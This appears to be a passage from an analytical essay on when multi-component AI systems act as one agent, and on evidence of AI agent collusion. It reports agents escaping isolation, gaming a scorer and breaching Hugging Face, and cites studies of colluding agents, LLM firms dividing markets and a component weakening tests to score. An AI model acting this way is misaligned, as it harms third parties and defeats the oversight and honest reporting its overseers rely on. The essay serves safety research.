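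A superintelligence deciding whether to copy itself would also have to consider whether the copies would stay loyal. Another comment on *AI will multiply* points out that even a perfect copy can become an adversary if its goal is indexical, meaning that the goal refers to whoever has it or to where they are. Suppose two copies at different sites each have the goal "keep my site running", and there is enough power for only one site. The copies are in direct conflict even though their goals are worded identically, because "my site" refers to a different place for each. They would not have this conflict if both had the goal "keep the Earth site running".

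An AI that foresaw this might remove such goals before copying itself, or keep its distant parts too simple to have goals. If it could do neither, it might prefer to stay in one place and accept the greater risk of being destroyed.

### Breakdown and wrong goals

Replication protects a system against parts that stop working or work incorrectly. Schneider counts a component as faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification, but an AI can work perfectly while pursuing a goal that its makers never wanted. If developers train a model with the wrong goal and run it on seven machines, all seven will vote for the same wrong action.

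Lamport and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. A broken radar may give meaningless readings, and their method then guarantees only that all the processors use the same readings. They also decline to define a bad plan, because it is hard to say precisely what one is. The designers of a missile defence system can settle that question separately, but whether a superintelligence's plans are bad is the main thing people need to know about it.

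Replication protects against only some changes to a system's goals after it starts running. If a damaged disk alters one copy, the other copies outvote it, and engineers can replace it with a good one. But if the copies learn as they work, replication ensures that they all learn the same things. An experience that shifts one copy's goals will shift the others' in the same way, so voting won't detect the change.

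Copies that learn separately, as the cut-off site on Mars might, would not all drift together, but comparing them would be less informative because there would be good reasons for them to differ. Engineers could also return every copy to a saved original from time to time. This would undo any drift, but it would also erase useful learning and preserve any flaws in the original.

Differences between the parts offer some protection against a shared wrong goal. Castro and Liskov recommend that each machine in a replicated service run different code on a different operating system, with its own password and its own administrator, so that one attack can't defeat them all. The equivalent for goals would be to use models from different developers with different training. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that this would help, but less than it would if the models failed independently. Knight and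 Leveson also had a reference program that gave the right answers, which a test of goals would lack.

Voting is also harder between systems that differ. Earlier researchers had found that correct programs could seem to disagree because they rounded numbers differently, so Knight and Leveson gave all the students the same function for comparing numbers. No such function exists for plans. Two excellent models asked to plan a city's transport system would produce different designs, and neither would be a mistake. A vote makes more sense on a narrow question, such as whether to allow a particular action. Even then, voting makes things worse if most of the models are more likely than not to answer wrongly.

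A disagreement between two programs can still be useful when nobody knows which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system in Sweden that ran two different programs and switched the signals to red whenever their results differed. They also say the Airbus A310 used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings. If the outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. An AI system could likewise stop and call a person whenever two different models disagreed about an action.

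This works only if stopping is safe, as it usually is for a train. It may not be safe for a system in the middle of a surgical operation, or for a site on Mars that can't reach anyone. Stopping whenever the models disagree also slows the system down, and many of the disagreements will be harmless. Engineers who wanted the system to run smoothly would be tempted to make its parts more alike, and so would a superintelligence that wanted all its parts to serve one goal. Making the parts more alike would remove differences that might have exposed a wrong goal.

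## Whether a core with many components is one agent or a network

A replicated system makes one decision at a time no matter how many machines it runs on, so there is little reason to count it as more than one agent. A core that directs thousands of components is harder to classify, because the components do different things at the same time and each has information the others lack. A principal who sees such a system as a network may come to rely on one part to expose another, but won't expect this if they see it as one agent.

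People have proposed several tests of whether many parts make one agent. The tests measure different things, and a hierarchical system can pass one and fail another.

### Conflicts of interest and cut cables

In the discussion of *AGIs as collectives*, one reader doubted that there is a natural line between a single AI and many. Some objects in the solar system are clearly planets, but astronomers have to choose a criterion, such as being round, to classify borderline icy bodies. AI has borderline cases too. For example, developers could train a single neural network to imitate the joint work of a vast number of people consulting one another.

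One of the two criteria the reader suggested is whether predicting the parts' behaviour requires game theory. If one program models another and randomises its own actions so the other can't predict them, the two are partly opponents and count as separate agents. The processors of a chess program have no reason to do this, since they share a final goal.

Parts that share a goal can still coordinate badly. Two people who meet in a corridor both want to get past but may step to the same side, and the copies of Claude in Sumner's project shelved one another's work even though their goals didn't differ. The criterion therefore works best as a test for conflicts of interest, because poor coordination doesn't show that there are two agents.

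The other criterion is whether two halves of a system would both keep pursuing goals if every cable between them were cut. If so, they are two agents. A replicated system built by Castro and Liskov's method counts as one agent, because at most one side would have enough machines to reach agreement.

The scissors test gives an odd result for human beings, though. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and each half goes on perceiving and acting, so by this criterion everyone is already two agents. According to a comment on Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025), an essay about what counts as an individual AI, the two halves still largely cooperate after the operation because they have spent a lifetime learning to predict each other. Cutting the cables therefore shows whether the halves could function apart, not whether they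 are separate now. A principal might still want to know whether they could, since links fail and cores can be shut down.

Engineers might prefer to decide whether a system is one agent by tracing commands and information. It would look like one agent if every instruction came from one place and every result returned there. A hierarchical system is designed to pass this test, but in practice its core receives only summaries of the results. A replicated system fails the test because it has no centre, even though it is the clearest case of a single agent.

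### Judgements that most members reject

Philosophers asked whether companies and courts are agents well before they asked the same about AI systems. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, calls something an intentional agent if it has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group agent is a collective that itself meets these conditions.

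A puzzle known as the discursive dilemma shows that a court's belief is not simply shorthand for the beliefs of its judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the defendant did a certain thing and the contract forbade it.

| | Did the defendant do it? | Did the contract forbid it? | Is the defendant liable? |
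|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority holds that the defendant did it, that the contract forbade it, and that the defendant isn't liable. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, contrasts two procedures a group could use. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins, even though a majority accepts each premise for finding the defendant liable. If they vote on the two premises and let the verdict follow, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think the defendant should win. If there were three premises and each judge rejected a different one, the second procedure would produce a verdict that all three judges reject.

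A group can also reject a conclusion that most of its members accept. In a case from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, an appellant gets a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but a court that votes on each ground separately refuses it because neither ground has a majority.

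Changing the majority threshold doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit considered voting rules that treat all members alike, settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question, and allow members any consistent set of opinions. They proved that under any such rule, some combinations of members' opinions make the group's answers incomplete or contradictory. To stay consistent, the group has to overrule its members on something, and its view is then not simply theirs.

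This result is weaker than it may appear. The court's verdict follows from the rule and the judges' votes on the premises, so anyone who knew both could work it out without assuming the court has a mind. The judges may also vote strategically. If Judge 2 cares most about the outcome, Judge 2 can vote "no" on whether the defendant did it, which reverses the majority on that question and lets the defendant off. To foresee this, an observer has to look at the individual judges rather than the court.

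The dilemma matters for AI systems even if nobody calls them group agents. Suppose a core has three models check whether some code is correct and whether it is secure, and releases the code if a majority passes it on each question. One model passes it on both, one only on correctness, and one only on security. The core releases the code although two of the three models would have blocked it, and this happens without any collusion or dishonesty. A principal who had tested the models one by one on whether to release the code would have expected the core to block it.

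Discussion can also change the members' own opinions. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared six models' answers to moral dilemmas when they reasoned alone and when they talked in pairs or groups of three. In dilemmas about directly harming one person for the greater benefit of others, all six found the harm more acceptable in a group. Testing each model alone would not have revealed this shift. It is not a discursive dilemma, because the members' own opinions changed, and it doesn't make the groups agents.

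### Predicting the whole as if it were one agent

List's test for whether a group is an agent is whether we need to treat it as one to explain what it does. Economists treat firms as pursuing profit, and theorists of international relations treat states as strategic players, because theories built on these assumptions work. List argues that if our best explanations require a group's agency, we have provisional grounds for thinking that agency is real. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, since calling them an agent explains nothing.

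Acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent either. Workers who go on strike coordinate and may share an intention, but List locates the agency in the individual workers. Similarly, a diverse network whose members cooperate on one job may not be one agent. A group can still behave like an agent while its members fight over its direction for years, so a hierarchical system may be one agent even if its components conflict.

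Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) express this approach mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They start with a detailed model of the members and a simpler model in which the group is a single decision-maker with a goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what happens, including after someone intervenes to change the circumstances.

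One of their examples is a common kind of AI system made of an "actor" and a "critic". The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the actions that the critic rates highly. The actor aims for high predictions and the critic for accurate ones, so neither aims for the reward itself. Yet the pair acts as though it wants the reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-seeking agent is a faithful simplification of the pair. An inspector who examined the two parts separately would not find the whole system's goal in either.

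Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each citizen had preferences about pollution at home and worldwide, and each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model whose only players were the five countries. They compared the model's errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

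The five-player model's error was 0.142 when the median vote decided, against 1.248 for the baseline. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which uses payments to give voters a reason to be truthful, the error was 0.062 against 1.254. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was higher than the baseline's, at 5.077 against 4.645. So whether it was useful to treat a country as an agent depended on how it combined its citizens' votes. The random case is weaker evidence than the other two, because a random choice is hard for any model to predict.

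Under this definition, anything counts as an agent if its goal can be one that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore look for agents whose behaviour changes when circumstances do. They prove that, under certain conditions, no such agent can emerge from members whose policies (their rules for turning observations into actions) stay the same whatever else changes. This result is a useful start on ruling out collective agents, but a group of unchanging language models could still be harmful, because a fixed policy can be very clever.

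*What kinds of groups are group agents?* sets a stricter standard, arguing that a group must be an individual before it can be an agent. The group's own processes have to produce and sustain it, so that it runs down or fails if any of them stops. Present AI systems probably would not qualify, because people supply their electricity and repair their machines. This standard is too narrow for a principal worried about collusion, because components can depend on people for power and still act together against them.

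### How closely two components are related

The reader who proposed the scissors also listed the ways in which two AIs can be related, roughly from closest to most distant:

1. They are identical down to the last bit.
2. One is a later state of the other, with the same network and a memory updated by new observations.
3. They share an earlier state, and their memories have diverged since.
4. They run the same network but have no memory in common.
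5. Further training turned one network into the other.
6. Further training produced both networks from a common ancestor.
7. They have the same architecture and training environment, but training started from different random numbers.
8. They have the same architecture and different training.
9. They have different architectures.

Components that run one model under different instructions are usually at the fourth step. Sumner's reviewers were at this step because they ran the same model as the copy that wrote the code but didn't see its reasoning. If a core splits itself into several workers that all start with what it has read so far, the workers are at the third step. If a company trains the model further for each job, a specialist and the original model are at the fifth step, and two specialists are at the sixth.

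The difference between the third and fourth steps can depend on where an engineer puts an instruction. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a model that writes some code and then reads, further down the same text, an instruction to look for security flaws in it. While writing the criticism, the model can draw on the internal calculations it made when it first read the task. If those calculations contained a signal that it was time to defect against the people in charge, the critic would have the signal too. If the engineer puts the critic's instructions at the beginning instead, the model has to redo all its calculations. It might still arrive at the same signal from the same text, but it would not inherit the signal from the earlier calculations.

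The scale measures descent, which is a good guide to shared blind spots and to how well two components can predict each other, but a poor one to whether they have the same goals. Bit-identical copies can be enemies if their goals are indexical, meaning that each copy's goals refer to itself, as when each wants resources for itself. Two systems with different architectures could both want to cure malaria.

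### Trees, hands and individuals

Kulveit thinks people misjudge AI systems because they base their idea of an individual on human beings. When a climber reaches the summit of Everest, nobody asks whether the body or the mind got there, because the two always go together. In other organisms, it is less clear what counts as one individual. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has around 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. Someone can cut down one tree and leave the rest standing, which suggests many individuals. But by some estimates, the grove is the largest single organism on Earth, at 6,600 tons.

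An AI system offers at least as many candidates for what counts as the individual. It might be one conversation, the model that runs all the conversations, or a family of models that a company keeps updating under one name. It might be a character, such as Claude, which developers could probably recreate fairly faithfully by training a different model. Kulveit also suggests that separate models trained in similar ways might act as a loose collective, much as European colonists transformed continents without a common plan.

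What a system takes itself to be affects what it would do to preserve itself. A system that identified with its weights, the numbers that training produces, would have a reason to resist retraining. One that identified with a character might not mind moving to new weights, but would care a great deal about which conversations went into the next model's training data.

Whether a core is one agent or a network also affects any plan to set AIs against each other, because game-theoretic predictions depend on who the players are. Kulveit invites readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and have the hands fence. A real fight is almost impossible because each hand's controller knows too much about the other, but staging a fight is easy. Two copies of a model in a debate might likewise be one player staging a contest.

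The comparison fits some systems better than others. The hands share a brain that is constantly in touch with both, so they resemble components near the top of the reader's scale. Two copies with separate instructions and no shared memory can't exchange information that way, although their training may help each guess what the other will do. Kulveit presents the essay as an aid to intuition, and its practical advice doesn't depend on the toothpicks. Anyone with a safety plan should check whether it still works if the boundaries between the AIs aren't where they expected.

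### What a core has to leave to its components

A core would hardly need its components if it could see everything they see and foresee every choice they will face. Real cores delegate, so they have to judge their components' work from reports and a limited number of checks, just as people do with AI systems.

*An argument for expecting distributed, multi-agent AI systems* concludes that the parts of a large system will become separate individuals, because signals take time to travel and so different parts hold different information at any moment. The parts will hold different information, and this will lead them to different judgements, but it isn't enough to give them different goals. For example, scouts who each see a different valley can all serve one general's plan.

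A component can get a goal of its own from the way developers score it. Suppose the core asks a component to repair a program, and developers have trained the component on whether the program's tests pass. An honest repair passes 80 percent of the time, but the component could weaken the tests so that they always pass. If the core inspects a share *q* of the repairs and gives no credit when it finds weakened tests, honesty earns an average of 0.8 and cheating earns 1 − *q*. A component that seeks the score will cheat whenever the core inspects fewer than one repair in five. A component with the same discretion that wants working software, as the core does, will repair the program honestly even if the core never inspects its work.

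Developers can reduce the difference by rewarding components for a joint result. In one setup from *Different senses*, two copies of a model work on different parts of a mathematics problem, and each is rewarded only if they solve it together. This slows learning, because a copy may get credit for its partner's good work, but developers often have no way to divide the credit.

Developers can also do the reverse and create separate goals inside a single network. Suppose one model plays a red, a blue and a green player in the same game, and developers train each player's moves on that player's own score. Nothing then directly trains red to help green, although all three players share much of the network's computation. Similarly, a model trained in one way to write code and in another to criticise it might be best thought of as two agents, provided it can tell which job it is doing. So one network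 given different instructions may contain more than one agent, but the instructions alone don't determine whether it does.

A practical sign that a component has its own goal is that the goal survives a change of orders. If the core tells a component halfway through building a feature that nobody wants it any more, a component that was only serving the core's goal will stop, while one with its own stake in finishing may stall or carry on in secret. Giving components short tasks and no memory makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because every new copy could have the same goal in its weights. A misread instruction is enough to explain the empty stand-ins in the Bun project, without assuming that a component had its own goal.

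Training may also make components act more like one agent. In the comment about divided brains, which Claude wrote from a reader's notes, a model learns to solve large tasks by calling on copies of itself. Training would favour copies that behave like parts of a larger agent. If people later asked these copies to check one another, they might keep cooperating even without exchanging messages. This is a conjecture, and the comment expresses uncertainty about how far the comparison goes. If it is right, the training that keeps a core's components loyal to the core would also make them worse at exposing one another.

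### A few minds or millions of workers

People disagree about how to count the systems that already exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that he expects one to five companies to dominate unless governments coordinate to prevent it. Each would run a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. If those AIs are superintelligent, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything, from what armies of robots do to what people read on their phones.

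An earlier argument about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, included reasons for and against counting this way. On one side, the copies of GPT-4 had the same values and memories, and they all changed together when OpenAI upgraded the model. They had no factions or power struggles, and arguably had less internal conflict than a person torn between wanting to work and wanting to sleep.

The other side replied that the copies didn't act as a unit, as a brain's neurons do. Each copy provided a limited service and had no long-term plans with the others, and its values varied somewhat with its instructions. They also argued that it was too early to say the copies would form no factions, because nobody had yet watched large groups of them deal with one another. The first side answered that different instructions probably wouldn't produce differences deep enough for conflict, and that companies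 were working to build a model's values into its weights, which all the copies share.

Large numbers of copies now work together, which makes the question easier to study. The opposing assignments in the Navier–Stokes project show that instructions can put copies on opposite sides of a task, but this is weak evidence about what the copies would do if they shared an interest outside that task.

Much of the dispute comes from counting for different purposes. Kokotajlo is counting sources of values, so he treats a million copies with the same values as one mind, even if they never communicate. Someone who wants to know how much work the copies can do, or what each knows, should count a million workers. A principal who wants checks should count independent decisions, and that number will usually be much closer to Kokotajlo's ten than to a million. Kokotajlo's figure depends on the values staying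 in the weights. If copies keep their own long memories and learn from them, the number of minds could grow without any company training a new model.

### The three architectures compared

The tests agree about replicated systems and come apart over the others.

| Test | Replicated system | Hierarchical system | Diverse network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts have conflicting interests? | No | Only if some components have ends of their own | Usually |
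| If someone cuts the cables, do both sides go on pursuing ends? | No, if acting requires agreement | The core does; components finish their tasks and stop, unless they have ends of their own | Yes |
| Do commands and information run through one place? | No, but every copy has the same information | Yes, though the core sees only part of it | No |
| Can the whole reach a judgement that most parts reject? | No, because working copies agree | Yes, if the core combines separate reports | Yes, if the network has a procedure for deciding |
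| Does treating the whole as one agent predict what it does? | Yes | Mostly, while the core can correct its components | Only if something unites its members' decisions |

A hierarchical system is therefore one agent to the extent that its components drop their aims when the core changes its orders. This can vary within a single system. The components that fetch documents may only carry out orders, while one that has negotiated with the same suppliers for a year, has its own memory and is scored separately may be more like an employee. A diverse network is many agents unless it makes decisions as a whole through a procedure or an agreement.

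### When one agent is a singleton

Being one agent is not enough to make a system a singleton, because Bostrom also requires that it be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A replicated system that keeps a bank's accounts is plainly one agent, but it isn't supreme over anything. Kokotajlo's ten minds would not be a singleton either if some of them could resist the rest.

Bostrom includes internal threats, and a hierarchical system is most exposed to these. Suppose a core has no outside rivals left, but its components run the power stations and the chip factories. If enough of them have their own goals and could together replace the core, it rules only with their consent. Whether the whole system is still a singleton depends on what would happen if they replaced it. A republic does not lose its supremacy when voters remove a president, because the rules for removing presidents are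 part of the republic. Similarly, if components could replace a core under settled rules, and the new core would inherit all the old one's powers, the system could be a singleton even though no particular core was secure. If the components would instead split into rival camps, the system is not a singleton even before they do.

The main internal danger to a replicated system is a change that affects all its copies at once, since voting can't correct it.

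A diverse network can also be a singleton if it acts as a single agent at the highest level. The ten minds could set up a council whose decisions none of them could defy, and still disagree about nearly everything, as the citizens of a world republic would. But if the council took a separate majority vote on each question, it could accept two premises and reject what follows from them, like the three judges, and end up with policies that work against one another. To steer the world in any consistent direction, it would need a procedure that sometimes overruled its own majorities.

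Even without a council, the ten minds could be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense if they came to hold fundamentally the same values. Cutting the cables between them would still leave ten working systems, all working towards the same ends, and people who opposed those ends could not turn to any of the ten for help.

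## What has been observed of collusion between AI agents

Researchers can test what present AI models do, but they can't yet test whether ten superintelligent minds would side with one another against people. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on an attack that nobody had asked for. In all of this evidence, collusion is hard to distinguish from correlated behavior.

If two AI reviewers both approve a program that contains a back door, they may have colluded, each keeping quiet because it expected the other to. They may instead share a blind spot, in which case their approvals are correlated but not collusive. A principal could try to find out which by telling the second reviewer that a strict reviewer from another developer has replaced the first. A reviewer that missed the back door will probably miss it again, while one that was relying on its partner's silence now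 has a reason to report it. Replacing the first reviewer in secret would not be enough, because the second acts on what it expects, and it can expect a copy of itself to stay silent without exchanging any messages with it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Correlation is the easier of the two to measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of many language models. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so counting how often they agree is not enough to show whether their mistakes are correlated. If two models make independent mistakes, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions when each is 90 percent accurate, but on only 50 percent when each is 50 percent accurate.

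Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It applies to multiple-choice questions, and if each model picks a single option, it is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which both models pick the same option. Chance agreement is the share we would expect from two models that are equally accurate but make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options.

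Suppose two models each get 70 percent of a set of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 49 percent of the questions and both wrong on 9 percent. When both are wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time, or on 3 percent of all questions, so chance agreement is 52 percent. If the models actually pick the same option on 76 percent of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A score of 0 means that their answers are no more alike than their accuracy predicts. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two options count as similar even if they choose different ones.

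Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

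In another experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of those from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41). The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84 across judges. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

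Anthropic advised using a separate agent as the judge because Claude favours its own findings. The judging experiment suggests that a separate agent running a different model may still favour work that resembles its own. Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes among programs written by 27 students, and models from different companies now show the same problem. A principal who uses models from five developers as reviewers therefore gets fewer than five independent opinions, and if the trend continues, that number will fall as models improve.

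All 130 models date from before February 2025 and are far weaker than current ones. Goel and colleagues could not show that similarity causes the judges' bias, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge and reasoning, whereas collusion depends on how a model acts on what it knows. Two models could have all the same gaps in their knowledge of chemistry and still differ in whether they would report a partner. The study is therefore good evidence about common-cause failures but only indirect evidence about collusion.

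### A private channel between two ordinary agents

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for collusion directly. They gave teams of agents a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs, transferring patients between hospitals or scheduling meetings. Each agent controlled some of the decisions. The agents discussed the task for several rounds before acting, and the team received a joint score.

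Nakamura and colleagues define two or more agents as colluding if their choices lower the team's joint score by at least a set amount from what it would otherwise have been. The definition doesn't mention intentions, so a pair of agents that was merely incompetent could meet it. The researchers therefore also measured who benefited. An agent's "regret" is the number of points it lost by not making its best choice, given what everyone else did. If the members of a pair lose 1 point each on average and the other agents lose 4, the pair has a "coalition advantage" of 3. Separately, GPT-5.4 rated how collusive the messages were from 0 to 5.

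The main experiment covered 19 models. Two agents in each team got a private channel in addition to the public one, with no instruction to collude. The pair's advantage rose for 11 models compared with teams that had only the public channel. When the pair had instructions to maximise their own combined reward, the advantage rose for 15.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a secret channel. The count of 11 is weak support for this. If the channel made no difference, and each model's result was as likely to go up as down, 11 or more of the 19 would still go up about one time in three. For 15 or more, the chance is about one in a hundred, so the effect of the prompt is much harder to put down to luck. (This calculation ignores how large each change was.)

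The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. One message they reproduce suggests that the extra room matters. An agent that had not been instructed to collude told its partner which job it was taking and proposed that the two avoid duplicating work, which a helpful colleague might have posted in public. An agent prompted to collude instead suggested steering the others towards the heavy work so that the pair could keep to light jobs. Ordinary planning counts as collusion under the measure if it gives two agents an advantage over the rest, even if neither meant any harm.

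The agents' messages were also a poor guide to their actions. Without the prompt, the rating of the messages rose by a point or more for only 2 of the 19 models, although the pair's advantage rose for 11, so some pairs gained without writing anything that looked suspicious. Other agents planned to collude but then often chose actions that weren't collusive, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". The plan may have been too hard to carry out, or the agents may have coordinated badly. Across the models, ratings and advantage had a weak negative correlation. A principal who read only the messages would therefore have missed some collusion and raised alarms about plans that the agents didn't carry out.

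Further experiments gave the colluders explicit instructions and varied their circumstances. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their assigned goals, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. When coalitions with the resource agent were instructed to damage the team's result even if this also harmed them, they raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret was between 0.04 and 0.09 when such coalitions were only looking after themselves.

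Colluders could also try to persuade the other agents. Presenting a bad option as friendly advice worked most consistently. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired, because the colluders all went for the same attractive job and got in each other's way. In the worst case, this raised their own regret to more than two and a half times its level without persuasion.

Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, and the tasks were too short for memory or delayed retaliation to matter. The researchers also knew which agents were in the coalition, but a principal would not. Colluders may not know who their partners are either, but *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models can find a willing partner in ordinary discussion, at least when a prompt has given both of them the role of colluder.

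### Firms that divide a market

Pierucci and Galisai argue that well-aligned agents can drift into collusion. With several co-workers, they tested whether rules can prevent it in a Cournot game, where firms decide at the same time how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. The game had several products and many rounds.

Firms might divide such a market between them because each can earn more that way. Suppose two firms can each make two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total number of units of it that they make. If they compete in both products, each firm makes 4 units of each, the price is 4, and each firm earns 32. If each firm keeps to one product, it makes 6 units, sells them at 6 and earns 36. Buyers then get fewer units and pay 50 percent more for each one.

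Either firm could raise its earnings to 45 for one round by also making 3 units of the other firm's product, so the division lasts only if neither does this. Over many rounds, both have a reason to refrain, since each can punish the other later, as with the agents in Christiano's example who let each other steal cookies.

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by language models divided up a market without communicating directly. Pierucci, Galisai and their co-workers repeated that set-up with six pairs of firms. In three pairs, both firms ran on the same model, and in the other three they ran on different models. Each pair played under three conditions, with 90 runs per condition across all pairs.

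In the first condition, the firms had only their profits to consider. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, a public rulebook listed penalties for collusive outcomes and ways for a firm to return to good standing. One program compared the market's results with the rulebook, and another imposed the penalties. Neither program altered the firms' decisions, so the firms changed their behaviour only because collusion was now penalised or because they could see the rules.

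Without rules, severe collusion appeared in half of the runs. The enforced rulebook reduced this to 5 of 90 runs (5.6 percent) and lowered the average severity from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

The written ban failed, but in the Bun project the workarounds stopped within hours once Sumner told his reviewers to reject them. The difference is probably that the reviewers had nothing to gain from approving bad code, whereas the firms had to give up profit to obey. If so, instructions not to collude are least useful when agents have the most to gain from colluding.

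Correlation may explain some of these results too. The severity scale depends on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated the market becomes. A firm that did well with one product in the early rounds might never try the other, and two firms that settled on different products this way would appear to have divided the market even if they weren't cooperating. Pierucci and Galisai cite research by Abada and Lambin (2023) suggesting that incomplete exploration can look like collusion. Penalties for specialising would break up the pattern whatever its cause, so the rulebook's success doesn't show that the firms had been cooperating. Buyers lose either way, but a principal who wants to predict what the same agents would do elsewhere needs to know the cause.

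The market also differs from a case of dishonest review because each agent served its own firm well. A company whose pricing agent colludes with a competitor's may be happy with it and prefer not to investigate, so the pressure to stop this kind of collusion has to come from buyers or regulators.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened. They were Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message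 board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into part of its systems.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be solved that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

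Correlation alone can't explain this behaviour. The agents asked each other questions, shared results and divided up the work. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. That supports the view that safety tests have to cover groups as well as their members.

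The coordination was also against the principal's interests. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside what they were allowed to do. So it was collusion, though of a limited kind. OpenAI had not asked any of these agents to check another, so we can't tell from the incident whether a checker would have kept quiet. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

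### Whether the copies acted as one

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the agents on the board, 700 joined the attack and 500 didn't, which seems odd if copies of a model act as one.

Timing probably explains most of this split. According to Wijk and colleagues, 533 agents were active on the board during the attack, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined, so copies that faced the choice overwhelmingly made the same one. Many of the board's other users had presumably stopped running before the attack began. We learn little from the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board, because they never faced the choice.

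The agents' shared weights may not be the only reason for this behaviour. A newcomer found a board full of agents already at work, and some of them asked it for help or assigned it a job. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined, so the behaviour wasn't unique to one model, although both models came from the same company. To separate the effect of shared weights from the influence of other agents, researchers would have to offer the same opportunity to copies that had seen none of those agents' messages.

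The start of the message board looks more like correlation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the internal model's agents during a period when agents already had an unintended message board, so the copies may have learned in training that contacting one another was useful. On 8 July, some agents set up one board, and about five hours later another agent started the main one without knowing about the first. Once the main board existed, the agents that found it could coordinate deliberately. Correlation between copies can thus lead to collusion, because copies that independently look for partners in the same place will find each other there.

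In other respects, the copies behaved like separate agents. Each had its own task and budget. Some acted as recruiters and pressed agents with little budget left hard to take risks for the group. The agents sometimes clashed, and they eventually developed a way to sign messages because of impersonation. The processors of a chess program do not need to persuade one another or prove who they are. By the test that looks for conflicts of interest, these copies were a group with a strong common aim rather than a single agent.

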